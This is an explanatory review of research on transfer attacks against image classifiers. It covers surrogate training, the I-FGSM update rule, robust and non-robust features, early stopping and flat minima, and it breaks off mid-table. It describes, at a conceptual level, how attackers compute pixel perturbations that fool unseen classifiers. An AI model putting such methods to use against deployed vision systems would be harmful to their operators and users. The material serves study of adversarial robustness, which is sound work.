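# Early stopping, flat minima and weight averaging in surrogate models for transfer attacks

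## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and the shape of the loss

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, and today it is nearly always a deep neural network. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes so that the classifier mislabels an image it had labelled correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers fail on adversarial images far more often than on images with random noise of much larger magnitude. They also describe transferability, which makes adversarial images a security problem because an image perturbed to fool one network often fools a second network too.

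An attacker who has a classifier's weights can compute a perturbation on it directly. Most attackers do not have them, so they train their own classifier, called the surrogate model, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it also works on the unseen target model. In the usual version of this setting, the attacker does not know the target's weights or architecture and cannot query it. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) therefore tunes its settings on a separate set of target models, since tuning on the real ones would amount to querying them. It does make the generous assumption that the attacker has the same training data as the target. This is easy to justify for public image collections such as CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs, usually in a thousand classes), but harder for a company's private model.

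Transfer success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and target networks are. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) computed perturbations on one ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and tested them on eight ImageNet classifiers. The attack succeeded on 45.3% of images against another, independently trained ResNet-50, and on 28.8% to 31.5% against close relatives of the ResNet family. The success rate was 17.5% for DenseNet-201, 16.6% for VGG19, 10.4% for Inception v1 and 5.3% for Inception v3. Transfer between different architectures is therefore the hard case, and an average over targets depends considerably on which targets the experimenters choose.

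### One step of the attack

Nearly all the experiments on surrogate training use the same basic attack, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative" method (hence its other name, BIM). Let J(x, y) be the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y for image x. The attack starts from the original image x₀ and repeats one update:

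xₙ₊₁ = Clip { xₙ + α · sign( ∇ₓ J(xₙ, y) ) }

The gradient ∇ₓJ holds one number for every colour value of every pixel, and the sign of that number shows whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss. The attack uses only the sign, so every value moves by the same step α, up or down. Clip then brings back any value that is more than ε, the perturbation budget, from the original or outside the range from 0 to 255. With ε = 4 and α = 1, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124, and then stays at 124.

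Kurakin and colleagues mostly used budgets of 16/255 or less, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *Going Further* uses a smaller default budget ε, 4/255 of the pixel range, and takes 50 steps of ε/10 each. The steps add up to five times the budget, enough for a pixel to reach one edge of its allowed range, cross to the other and come back.

The success rate on a target is the share of perturbed images that the target assigns to any wrong class. Gubri and colleagues compute it on 1,000 test images that all ten of their targets classify correctly before perturbation, so a target's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate.

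The loss J in the update is the surrogate's, so a step that raises it may not raise the target's loss. If g is the surrogate's input gradient and h is the target's, a small step of size ε along sign(g) raises the surrogate's loss by about ε·Σ|gᵢ|, with every pixel contributing. The target's loss changes by about ε·Σ hᵢ·sign(gᵢ), so a pixel raises it where the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it where they have opposite signs. For example, with three pixels, g = (3, −2, 1), h = (1, 2, 1) and a step of 1, the surrogate's loss rises by 6, while the target's changes by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

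I-FGSM does not distinguish between these cases, and each further iteration follows the surrogate's gradient in either one. The perturbation can therefore overfit the surrogate, much as a model overfits its training set. One family of remedies changes the attack, for instance by adding momentum to the updates or randomly resizing the image between steps. The other trains a surrogate whose gradients are less specific to that model.

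### Robust and non-robust features

Why does anything transfer in the first place? The most influential answer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

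E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ β, for some β > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in an allowed set Δ(x):

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, the infimum running over δ in Δ(x)

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition with β well above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. (The original has ρ where β stands here; ρ is also the usual letter for a radius that comes up below.)

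Suppose a feature has an average y·f(x) of 0.5. If the allowed perturbations can lower y·f by at most 0.2, the average stays at or above 0.3 and the feature is robust. If they can lower it by 0.9, the average can fall to −0.4, and the feature then points, on average, to the wrong class. Robustness therefore depends on the perturbation budget ε, and an attacker with a larger ε can flip features that count as robust under a smaller one.

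Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not. Two networks trained on the same kind of data should therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that flips those features would mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on images whose labels matched only the non-robust features of a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

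Experiments like this need data that separate the two kinds of feature. Ilyas and colleagues built four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, and later work on surrogates reuses them.

The first two versions are made the same way, using a trained network. For each image x with label y, gradient descent changes the pixels of an unrelated training image over 1,000 steps, until the network's last internal layer responds to it nearly as it does to x. The changed image is then stored with the label y. Whatever the network does not use stays as it was in the unrelated image, so it carries no information about y. If the network is adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed images so that it resists them, the result is the robust dataset. An ordinary network produces the so-called non-robust dataset.

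The other two versions change the labels. An image x of class y is perturbed within a small budget until an ordinary network classifies it as another class t, and is then stored with the label t. A person still sees y, so the label looks like a mistake. The class t is random in the random-label dataset and is always the class after y on the list in the deterministic-label dataset.

| Dataset | Network behind it | Label | Useful features it should hold | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
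|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | adversarially trained | original | mainly robust | 85.4% |
| Non-robust | ordinary | original | both kinds | 87.7% |
| Random-label | ordinary | random class | non-robust only | 63.3% |
| Deterministic-label | ordinary | next class | non-robust; robust ones point to the wrong class | 43.7% |

The accuracies are for networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on each dataset. Training on unaltered CIFAR-10 gives 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, the network trained on the robust dataset kept 48.2% accuracy, against 4.5% for the network trained on unaltered CIFAR-10. That budget limits the length of the whole perturbation (the L2 norm), while the 4/255 above limits the largest change to any pixel, so the two numbers are not comparable.

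The datasets' names overstate how cleanly they separate robust from non-robust features. The "non-robust" set also contains robust features, because an ordinary network uses both kinds and the recipe copies whatever the network uses. Benz, Zhang and Kweon make this point in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* and treat only the random-label set as purely non-robust. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge Gabriel Goh's finding that a little robust information leaks even into that set through the perturbations, enough for a small amount of test accuracy. All four sets hold features extracted from supervised classifiers, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether non-robust features are really useful at all.

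### Sharp and flat minima

The rival explanation of good surrogates starts from the shape of the training loss. Let w be the list of all the network's weights and L(w) the average loss on the training images. With the images fixed, L is a surface over weight space, and training moves w downhill on it. Near a minimum, the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes how steeply L rises. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace, the sum of all eigenvalues, is the total curvature over all directions.

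A different measure asks how far the loss can rise within a ball of radius ρ around the weights:

max L(w + e) − L(w), over all shifts e of length at most ρ

Gubri and colleagues take this definition from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016). Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima, and that models at these minima tend to be less accurate on new images.

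Different measures of sharpness can rank the same two minima differently. Suppose that the loss around minimum A is ½(40a² + 2b²), where a and b are the distances from the minimum along the two axes, and that around minimum B it is ½(24a² + 24b²). The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 40 at A and 24 at B, while the trace is 42 at A and 48 at B. Within a ball of radius 0.05, the loss rises by at most ½ · 40 · 0.05² = 0.05 at A and 0.03 at B. A is therefore sharper by the largest eigenvalue and by the worst rise within the ball, but B is sharper by the trace. With a radius of 0.3, both worst rises grow 36-fold, to 1.8 and 1.08. In a real network, the loss stops being approximately quadratic well before that radius, so the worst rise within a large ball also depends on features of the loss that the Hessian at the centre does not capture.

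The Hessian H of a real network is too large to write out. A ResNet-50 has more than twenty million weights, so its Hessian would have hundreds of trillions of entries. The software package *PyHessian* (2019) instead uses products of the Hessian and a vector. To find the top eigenvalue, it multiplies a vector by H repeatedly until the vector points in the direction of greatest curvature. To estimate the trace, it averages vᵀHv over random vectors v. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also describes these methods. *Going Further* applies the package at every epoch (one pass through the training data) to a random thousand CIFAR-10 training images.

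All these measures share a weakness, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) made well known. Changing a network's weights can make a minimum as sharp or as flat as one likes without changing the function the network computes. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, and its loss at x = 1 is ½(w₁w₂x − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and both bring the loss to zero, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) replies that such rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian, so the objection would apply equally to training by gradient descent. This is a fair defence of measuring curvature, but it does not help when comparing sharpness between networks with differently scaled weights.

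A transfer attack changes the image x and keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, so it depends directly on how the loss varies with x. In the toy network, the second derivative of the loss with respect to x is (w₁w₂)² = 1 at both weight settings. Two surrogates that compute the same function yield the same perturbations, however much their sharpness in weight space differs. If flat minima make better surrogates, it must be because training toward them tends to produce a different function.

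In *LGV*, Gubri and colleagues conjecture that the surrogate's loss and the target's loss are shifted relative to each other in input space (which they call feature space), so an adversarial image on a broad plateau of high surrogate loss is more likely to have a high loss on the target too. They propose that surrogates from flat regions of weight space have such plateaus. This link is an empirical claim, since flatness in one space does not imply flatness in the other. Some kinds of flatness in input space would also hinder the attacker. As they note, a completely flat surface would have no gradient for I-FGSM to follow.

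### The training schedule and the puzzle

The learning rate, which scales each training step, affects how far down the loss landscape a network gets. A standard step schedule holds the rate constant for a long stretch and then cuts it abruptly. *Going Further* trains its CIFAR-10 networks for 150 epochs, at a rate of 0.1 up to epoch 50, 0.01 up to epoch 100 and 0.001 to the end. It trains its ImageNet surrogates for 90 epochs, with tenfold cuts at epochs 30 and 60. On CIFAR-10, the baseline surrogate and the targets use the same settings so that the schedule doesn't favour either.

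Cutting the learning rate can let the weights settle, as the toy minimum A shows. Under plain gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along an axis by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature. At a rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 40, that factor is −3, so each step crosses the minimum and lands three times as far away on the other side. At a rate of 0.01, the factor is 0.6, so each step brings the weights closer to the minimum. In real training, momentum and the randomness of small batches change the numbers, but the loss still falls quickly after a cut.

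The network at the end of this schedule is normally the one to keep, because it has the lowest training loss and usually the best accuracy on new images, but measurements show that an earlier checkpoint makes a better surrogate. This is surprising because the target is an accurate network trained on the same data, and one would expect a more accurate surrogate to have more in common with it. Benz and colleagues found that transfer climbs steeply in the first epochs of the surrogate's training and then gradually declines. Gubri and colleagues saw it decline at the end of training on CIFAR-10 while the surrogate's own test accuracy was still rising. Other changes also help. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against the worst loss in a ball around the current weights, improves surrogates even at a strength that lowers their accuracy on ImageNet. Averaging the weights of several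 checkpoints (SWA) and sampling many plausible sets of weights from an approximate posterior have also raised success rates. These results raise the question of why a model that is worse at its own task, or no better at it, should be a better one to attack from.

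## Early checkpoints as surrogates: the experiments of 2020 and 2021

Early stopping entered research on transfer attacks through a study by Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) of how batch normalization affects the features a network learns. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance over the current batch of images, and designers of image classifiers use it widely because it helps training converge. The researchers concluded that batch normalization makes networks rely more on non-robust features, and that networks mainly learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. In the version published in 2021 at ICCV, a computer vision conference, they advised attackers to train the surrogate for fewer epochs, reasoning that robust features transfer better and are learned first.

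Until then attackers had trained their surrogates to the end by default. Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, attacked it at successive epochs and tested the perturbed images on five other networks. This experiment produced the steep rise and slow decline described above, and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet gave a similar curve. The curves show that stopping early helps but not why, because every weight in the network changes from one epoch to the next.

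Benz and colleagues' explanation is that late checkpoints depend too much on non-robust features. This seems to conflict with the work of Ilyas and colleagues, who had explained transfer by the non-robust features that networks share. But Gubri and colleagues point out that features robust to attacks within a given budget are still vulnerable to a larger budget or a different kind of limit. A surrogate with more robust features can therefore still produce effective perturbations, and these may transfer better if more targets share those features. Whether an early checkpoint is such a surrogate depends on the order in which networks learn features.

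### Local input gradient similarity

To study that order, Benz and colleagues needed to measure how robust a network's features are, separately from how useful they are. Accuracy under attack mixes the two, since a network that has learned very little scores badly under attack however robust its few features may be. They therefore defined local input gradient similarity, or LIGS. It compares the input gradient at an image x with the input gradient at the same image plus a little noise ν, and averages the cosine of the angle between them:

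LIGS = E[ ∇l(x, y) · ∇l(x + ν, y) / ( ‖∇l(x, y)‖ · ‖∇l(x + ν, y)‖ ) ]

Here l is the cross-entropy loss, and the average runs over images and noise, which by default is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. If noise turns a gradient of (3, 4) into (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If it turns the gradient into (4, −3), the cosine is 0. LIGS compares gradients from the same network, so it doesn't measure the similarity between a surrogate's gradients and a target's.

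The case for LIGS as a measure of robustness relies on earlier work linking robustness to local linearity, meaning that the loss is almost linear near each image. Benz and colleagues added an experiment that rewarded high LIGS during training. Accuracy under attack rose by a large margin, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LIGS fell during standard training but stayed close to 1 under adversarial training. It also fell under standard training when they replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise or adversarial perturbations. They interpreted the fall as a growing reliance on non-robust features, and results on the altered datasets of Ilyas and colleagues were consistent with this. A network trained on the robust dataset kept a LIGS above 0.9, while one trained on the random-label dataset ended very low.

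The random-label run also exposes a difficulty with LIGS, which can be high even when a network does no better than guessing. The network's accuracy stayed at chance for about 25 epochs while its LIGS rose, and LIGS fell sharply once the network began to learn. Benz and colleagues saw the same thing with several random seeds and suggest that the network may at first have been learning features that are robust but hardly useful.

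The problem is clearer with a two-class linear classifier. Its input gradient is always a multiple of one fixed weight vector, so for a given label the direction never changes and LIGS is exactly 1. This holds even if the classifier relies entirely on a faint pattern that a tiny perturbation would reverse. Real networks may be close to linear early in training. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) attributes a network's first performance gains almost entirely to learning a function correlated with a linear classifier. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.) LIGS could therefore fall because the network is becoming less linear, regardless of how robust its features are.

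### A dataset with conflicting features

Benz and colleagues also had evidence that does not depend on LIGS. In ordinary images, robust and non-robust features indicate the same class, so we cannot tell from accuracy which of them the network uses. They therefore built a dataset in which the two indicate different classes.

They started with images from the robust dataset that carry the robust features of class t + 1, added to each a perturbation carrying the non-robust features of class t, and labeled the result t. If t = 4, for example, a training image has the robust features of class 5, the non-robust features of class 4 and the label 4, so a network can get the label right by using either kind of feature. In an ordinary test image of class 5, both kinds belong to class 5. A network that learned from the robust features associates them with the label 4 and predicts 4, while one that learned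 from the non-robust features predicts 5. The shares of these two predictions give two accuracy curves, one aligned with robust features and one with non-robust features.

With batch normalization, the robust curve climbed to a peak of around 80% within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The non-robust curve rose slowly, overtook the robust curve and levelled off. The deterministic-label dataset, whose starting images are ordinary photographs, gave similar results. Benz and colleagues preferred their own version because ordinary photographs already contain non-robust features of their original class, which would confound the comparison.

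This is the best evidence of the period that networks can learn robust features before non-robust ones. It is weaker evidence for the claim by Benz and colleagues that the network then forgets most of the robust features. The network gives each test image only one label, so the two curves can never add up to more than 100%, and the robust curve has to fall if the non-robust one rises far enough. The network may have lost its robust features, or it may have kept them and given the non-robust ones more weight. The distinction matters for a transfer attack because any robust features the network has kept still contribute to its input gradient.

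The timing also does not fit well with the idea that transfer simply follows the balance between the two kinds of feature. The learning rate dropped at epochs 50 and 100, and the robust curve peaked long before the first drop. If transfer followed that balance, it should also peak early, but Gubri and colleagues later found that the best CIFAR-10 surrogates came just after the first drop. However, training on an artificial dataset may progress at a different pace from training on ordinary CIFAR-10.

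### Surrogates without batch normalization

If non-robust features harm transfer and batch normalization encourages them, then removing batch normalization should give a better surrogate without early stopping. Benz and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-50 surrogates and I-FGSM. The table gives success rates in percent and includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from their supplement for comparison.

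| Target | With batch normalization | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1 | 94.3 | 98.6 |
| VGG19 | 71.6 | 87.0 | 94.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.2 | 95.5 | 98.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.4 | 94.4 | 98.1 |
| Inception v3 | 34.2 | 72.1 | 96.5 |
| Average | 74.2 | 90.3 | 97.5 |

The average understates the gain in transfer. It includes a ResNet-50 target on which the ordinary surrogate scores 100%, presumably because surrogate and target are the same network. Over the other five targets, the average rises from 69.1% to 88.7%. The success rate rises most on Inception v3, the hardest target, where it more than doubles. Transfer also improves with a VGG19 surrogate on ImageNet (from 51.3% to 64.5% on average) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (from 71.4% to 89.6%). As with early stopping, the surrogate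 that transfers better is less accurate as a classifier. Without batch normalization, the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 71.6% instead of 76.5%.

Several other results link this gain to features. Networks without batch normalization had a higher LIGS throughout ordinary training, and on the conflicting-features dataset they followed the robust features the whole time. On the random-label dataset they never did better than chance. Benz and colleagues also made images from the features of one VGG16 and tested them on another. A network with batch normalization classified 75.3% of the images made from an unnormalized network as intended, compared with 45.6% when the roles were reversed, so the unnormalized network's features evidently transferred better.

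These results, like the adversarially trained surrogate in the table, support the view that surrogates transfer better when they rely less on non-robust features. They don't bear directly on early stopping, because they compare two different networks after full training and leave open whether one network's transfer declines over time for the same reason. Removing batch normalization also makes the input gradient more stable under noise, which could help transfer regardless of the mix of features, by making the perturbation less dependent on small details of the surrogate's loss.

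Batch normalization also complicates explanations based on the loss surface. On a ResNet-18, it made the training gradient more stable and predictable as the weights moved, but it made the input gradient less stable as the image changed. A network can therefore look smoother in weight space and less smooth in input space, although the weight-space measurement was taken over steps during training and is only weak evidence about the sharpness of the final minimum.

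### When reliance on non-robust features begins

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, looked for the same shift by attacking a network directly as it trained. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and attacked it with PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, every four epochs and more often at the start. They expected direct attacks to succeed less often early in training if the network learned robust features first. They measured the attack only on images that the network classified correctly, so that the early network's ordinary mistakes would not affect the result.

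The success rate rose slightly while the network's accuracy went from 60% to 80%, and then fluctuated around a constant level. Wang and Horne infer that at this stage the network starts using non-robust features to raise its accuracy. But they also write that networks use both robust and non-robust features from the beginning, and a slight rise is compatible with either statement. They concede that the experiment does not separate the effects of the two kinds of features.

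Their result fits poorly with a steady build-up of non-robust features over the rest of training, which the slow decline in transfer would seem to require. By this measure, the change is over early, when the network still misclassifies a fifth of the test images. The evidence is limited, though, because once a direct attack succeeds on most images, its success rate can't rise much further even if the network keeps changing. The success rate also measures how easily someone with the weights can fool the network, and a network can become easier to fool directly while becoming a worse surrogate.

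In *SGD on Neural Networks learns Robust Features before Non-Robust* (2021), Vikram Nitin found that training can follow two distinct pathways, only one of which shows the order in the title. Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, determine which pathway training follows. On the first, the network learns predictive robust features before predictive non-robust ones. On the second, it largely skips predictive non-robust features and quickly overfits the training images.

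So only some training settings produce the order that Benz and colleagues describe. The second pathway would also be a good test of their explanation. If a network never learns many predictive non-robust features, then under their explanation it should not become a worse surrogate, and any decline in its transfer would need another cause. Benz and colleagues saw a milder dependence on settings in their own runs. A high initial learning rate, such as 0.5, gave a higher LIGS early in training and a lower one at the end, while most of the other factors they varied, including network depth and width, made little difference.

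### Very non-robust features

The tension with Ilyas and colleagues remains, because non-robust features can both cause transfer and harm it only if they differ among themselves. In *Early Stop And Adversarial Training Yield Better surrogate Model* (2021), Zhang, Cho and colleagues attribute the harm to "very non-robust" features. On this view, moderately non-robust features can still make perturbations transfer between networks, and both early stopping and slight or full adversarial training help by keeping the very non-robust ones out of the surrogate.

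A simple example shows how such features could make I-FGSM attacks transfer less well. Suppose that the surrogate and target share a feature that contributes +1 to the loss gradient at some pixel. Early in training, nothing else in the surrogate responds to that pixel, so the attack raises its value and the target's loss goes up. Later, the surrogate acquires a brittle feature that the target lacks, which contributes −3. The gradient at the pixel is now −2, so the attack lowers the value and the target's loss goes down. Brittle features are likely to outweigh others because a feature that a tiny perturbation can reverse must respond strongly to small changes in the pixels.

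The example works only because the target lacks the brittle feature. If the target had it too, the perturbation would transfer even better. The hypothesis therefore depends on the most brittle features being largely specific to one network, which the definition of a non-robust feature does not guarantee. One could leave robustness out of the explanation and say that long training adds features specific to the surrogate.

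Zhang and colleagues test their hypothesis by zeroing filters. A filter is one of the small pattern detectors that a convolutional layer learns, and setting it to zero removes its contribution to both the network's output and its input gradient. If removing the filters with the most brittle responses improves transfer, those filters were hindering the attack. Zeroing filters is more targeted than early stopping because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. However, it cannot establish when in training the harmful filters arose, and removing filters may also simplify the whole network's gradient, which could itself improve transfer.

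Together, these papers made the feature account the usual explanation for why early stopping helps transfer, until Gubri and colleagues tested it on surrogates and targets trained on the altered datasets and argued against it.

### Later evidence on the order of learning

Networks can learn non-robust features early in training. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) planted such features in the training images, and networks trained in the ordinary way used them to classify images almost perfectly from the start. By contrast, the network of Benz and colleagues needed about 25 epochs to learn anything from the random-label dataset. The order in which networks learn features seems to depend on how easy each feature is to learn. Non-robust features in natural images may usually be harder to learn than robust ones, in which case this difficulty,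 rather than their lack of robustness, would explain the order that Benz and colleagues saw.

Ease of learning also matters in recent theory. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses small networks on a task where the true label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, so neither input predicts it alone. The networks first learn a simple shortcut, a spurious feature that matches the label in most of the training data but is not part of the true rule. Being spurious is different from being non-robust, so the theorem does not confirm either side in the dispute over surrogates.

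Robust and non-robust features may overlap too much for a network to learn one kind strictly before the other. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small patterns inside larger robust ones, as a detector for a patch of fur texture might respond to part of an animal's outline. The paper tests this with a classifier trained on data in which only non-robust features were useful and evaluated on images in which only robust features were. The classifier scored well above chance, which should not happen if the two kinds have nothing in common. If they overlap this much, a network that learns a robust pattern early also learns some non-robust ones.

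Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for useful non-robust features beyond the standard photograph collections. Models they trained on such features alone scored well above chance on five medical classification tasks. The result concerns how common these features are and doesn't address the order in which models learn features.

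The closest recent parallel to the early-checkpoint findings is *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which studied natural corruptions such as noise, blur and contrast changes. In a ResNet-18, the first layers responded most similarly to clean and corrupted versions of an image early in training. This similarity then declined in the first layers but not in the deeper ones. Freezing the first layers of a ResNet-50 early and training the rest as usual raised its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the first layers to an earlier state partway through training, and then changing them only slowly, gave 43.1%.

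Ordinary training therefore seems to remove some of the robustness that a network has early on. This is limited evidence about surrogates, for two reasons. First, Yang and colleagues also found that first layers from early in training led to a flatter loss surface under perturbation, so their experiments do not show whether features or flatness explain the results. Second, robustness to corruptions cannot stand in for robust features, because it varies with the type of corruption. Benz and colleagues found that networks without normalization handled noise better than normalized networks did, but handled fog and changes of contrast worse.

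## Testing the feature explanation on robust and non-robust datasets

If early checkpoints transfer well because they rely mostly on robust features, then the benefit of stopping early should depend on which features the surrogate and the target use. *Going Further* (Gubri et al.) tested this with the altered versions of CIFAR-10 built by Ilyas et al. Its experiments used surrogates trained on altered data to attack ordinary targets, and an ordinary surrogate to attack targets trained on altered data. Stopping early helped in every combination tested, which the feature explanation would not lead us to expect. How much this proves depends on what the datasets contain and on what we can infer about features from attack success rates.

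### The X-shaped prediction

Suppose that a network first learns mainly robust features and later mainly non-robust ones. Gubri and colleagues reason that transfer based on robust features should then fall between the early-stopping point and the end of training, while transfer based on non-robust features should rise. Plotted against the epoch, the two success rates would cross in an X. Gubri (2023) adds in his doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, that the prediction only applies after initial convergence. An untrained network has no useful features of either kind, so both curves have to rise at first.

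A small model shows why the curves should cross. Let the surrogate's input gradient consist of a robust part of length r and a non-robust part of length n, at right angles to each other. One target uses only the robust features, so its gradient points along the first part, and another uses only the non-robust features, so its gradient points along the second. The cosines between the surrogate's gradient and the two targets' gradients are then

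r / √(r² + n²) for the robust target and n / √(r² + n²) for the non-robust target.

The squares of the two cosines add up to 1, so one can fall only if the other rises. If (r, n) goes from (4, 3) to (3, 4) during training, the cosine with the robust target falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the cosine with the non-robust target rises from 0.6 to 0.8. I-FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the cosine only roughly predicts the success rate, but the trade-off is the same.

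### Surrogates trained on altered data

In the first experiment, Gubri and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the robust dataset and one on the non-robust dataset, and compared them with a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered CIFAR-10. They attacked each surrogate at successive epochs, starting from the same ordinary test images, and averaged the success rate over ten targets trained on unaltered CIFAR-10. They repeated the procedure three times with new surrogates.

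All three surrogates transferred best around epochs 50 and 100, when the schedule cuts the learning rate, and less well in the epochs that followed, and their curves did not cross. The pattern held for each of the ten targets, which included ResNets, DenseNets, two VGG networks, an Inception network and a ConvMixer. Gubri had reported the same pattern for nine targets in the thesis, and described the curves for the two altered datasets as scaled versions of the ordinary curve.

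The benefit varies a lot between targets. With the ordinary surrogate and a budget of 4/255, using the weights from epoch 54 instead of the final ones raised the success rate from 27.8% to 45.5% on VGG13 and from 26.3% to 44.3% on VGG19. On another ResNet-50, the rate rose only from 81.2% to 87.8%, partly because there was less room for improvement.

The surrogate trained on the robust dataset is harder to reconcile with the feature explanation than the one trained on the non-robust dataset. Its transfer declined, but the explanation implies that it should level off after the early epochs, because the robust dataset contains few useful non-robust features for the surrogate to shift towards. The high local input gradient similarity (LIGS) that Benz and colleagues measured on this dataset also suggests that transfer should level off. A defender of the explanation could reply that a network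 trained on this dataset is still fairly brittle. The one that Ilyas and colleagues trained lost much of its accuracy under a small attack, so many of its correct answers depended on something that the attack could change.

The decline of the non-robust surrogate is much weaker evidence, because its training data contain robust features as well as non-robust ones. When Benz and colleagues trained a network on this dataset, its LIGS was between the values for the robust and random-label datasets, as one would expect of a mixture. On their account, such a network should learn the two kinds of features in the same order as an ordinary network, so early stopping should help. The rising arm of the X follows only if the dataset contains only non-robust features.

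The random-label and deterministic-label datasets come much closer to that, but Gubri and colleagues left them out of this experiment because training on them was unstable. Even on the non-robust dataset, they had to lower the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05. Training on the two omitted datasets still looks feasible, because Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the random-label dataset with an initial rate of 0.01, and Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on both.

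That run would be more informative than either of the two existing ones. A surrogate trained on data where only non-robust features are useful cannot lose transfer by giving up robust ones, so if its success rate also peaked and then declined, a shift from robust to non-robust features could not be the reason. For a fair comparison, the ordinary surrogate would need the same low learning rate, since the rate may affect when the peak occurs and how high it is.

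### Targets trained on altered data

The second experiment does use the purely non-robust datasets, because it uses the altered data to train the targets. Gubri and colleagues trained four ResNet-50 targets, one on each altered dataset. They attacked all four from every epoch of a ResNet-50 surrogate trained on unaltered CIFAR-10, again with three runs. The same surrogate epoch was best against all four targets.

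This result is stronger evidence against the feature explanation than the first one. The useful features in the random-label and deterministic-label datasets are non-robust and came from a trained network. If an ordinary surrogate keeps acquiring such features until the end of training, its late checkpoints should have more in common with the models trained on these two datasets than its early checkpoints do. The success rate of its attacks on those models should therefore keep rising, or at least not fall.

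The deterministic-label target is a stronger test because its training data pair robust features with the wrong class. A perturbation that weakens the robust features of the correct class removes evidence for a wrong answer, which can help the target. A surrogate that relies heavily on robust features should therefore be at a disadvantage against this target, yet the early checkpoint still did best.

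The perturbation budget was 16/255 for the robust target, 2/255 for the non-robust one, and 1/255 for the random-label and deterministic-label ones. The budgets had to differ because the targets vary so much in vulnerability that a single budget would almost never fool some of them or would fool others nearly every time. Gubri and colleagues note that the heights of the four curves are therefore not comparable. The positions of the peaks can still be compared if the best epoch doesn't depend on the budget, which could be checked by attacking every target with several budgets.

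If anything, though, the choice of budgets should have favored the feature explanation. Robust features hardly change within 1/255, so an attack that small has to work mainly through non-robust features, and late checkpoints should be better surrogates for it. A budget of 16/255 is large enough to change many features that count as robust under smaller budgets, so early checkpoints should be better at that budget. Under the feature explanation, these budgets should therefore have moved the peaks further apart, but the peaks still coincided.

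The experiment also covers only CIFAR-10, with a single target for each dataset, and all four targets have the same architecture as the surrogate. With ordinary targets, early stopping helped most on the VGG networks, so the experiment would be worth repeating with other architectures.

### Learning order and transfer

Gubri and colleagues use how well perturbations transfer between two networks as a proxy for the similarity of the networks' representations, meaning the features they have learned. They conclude that an early checkpoint is more similar to both robust and non-robust features than the fully trained network is, and they therefore question whether networks learn robust features first.

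The five-architecture experiment of Ilyas and colleagues gives the proxy some support. But transfer, unlike similarity, depends on which network is the surrogate and which is the target. Perturbations from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Benz and colleagues fooled ordinary networks almost every time, while adversarially trained networks are hard to fool by design. The success rate also depends on how vulnerable the target is, but this cannot create the peak because the target is fixed within each curve. However, the surrogate's gradient can become less useful for reasons other than a change in the features the surrogate shares with the target.

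To see how, we can add a third part of length s to the surrogate's gradient in the model above. This part represents whatever is specific to this surrogate, and it is perpendicular to both targets' gradients. The numbers below are invented to show what is possible.

| Checkpoint | Robust part r | Non-robust part n | Specific part s | Cosine with robust target | Cosine with non-robust target |
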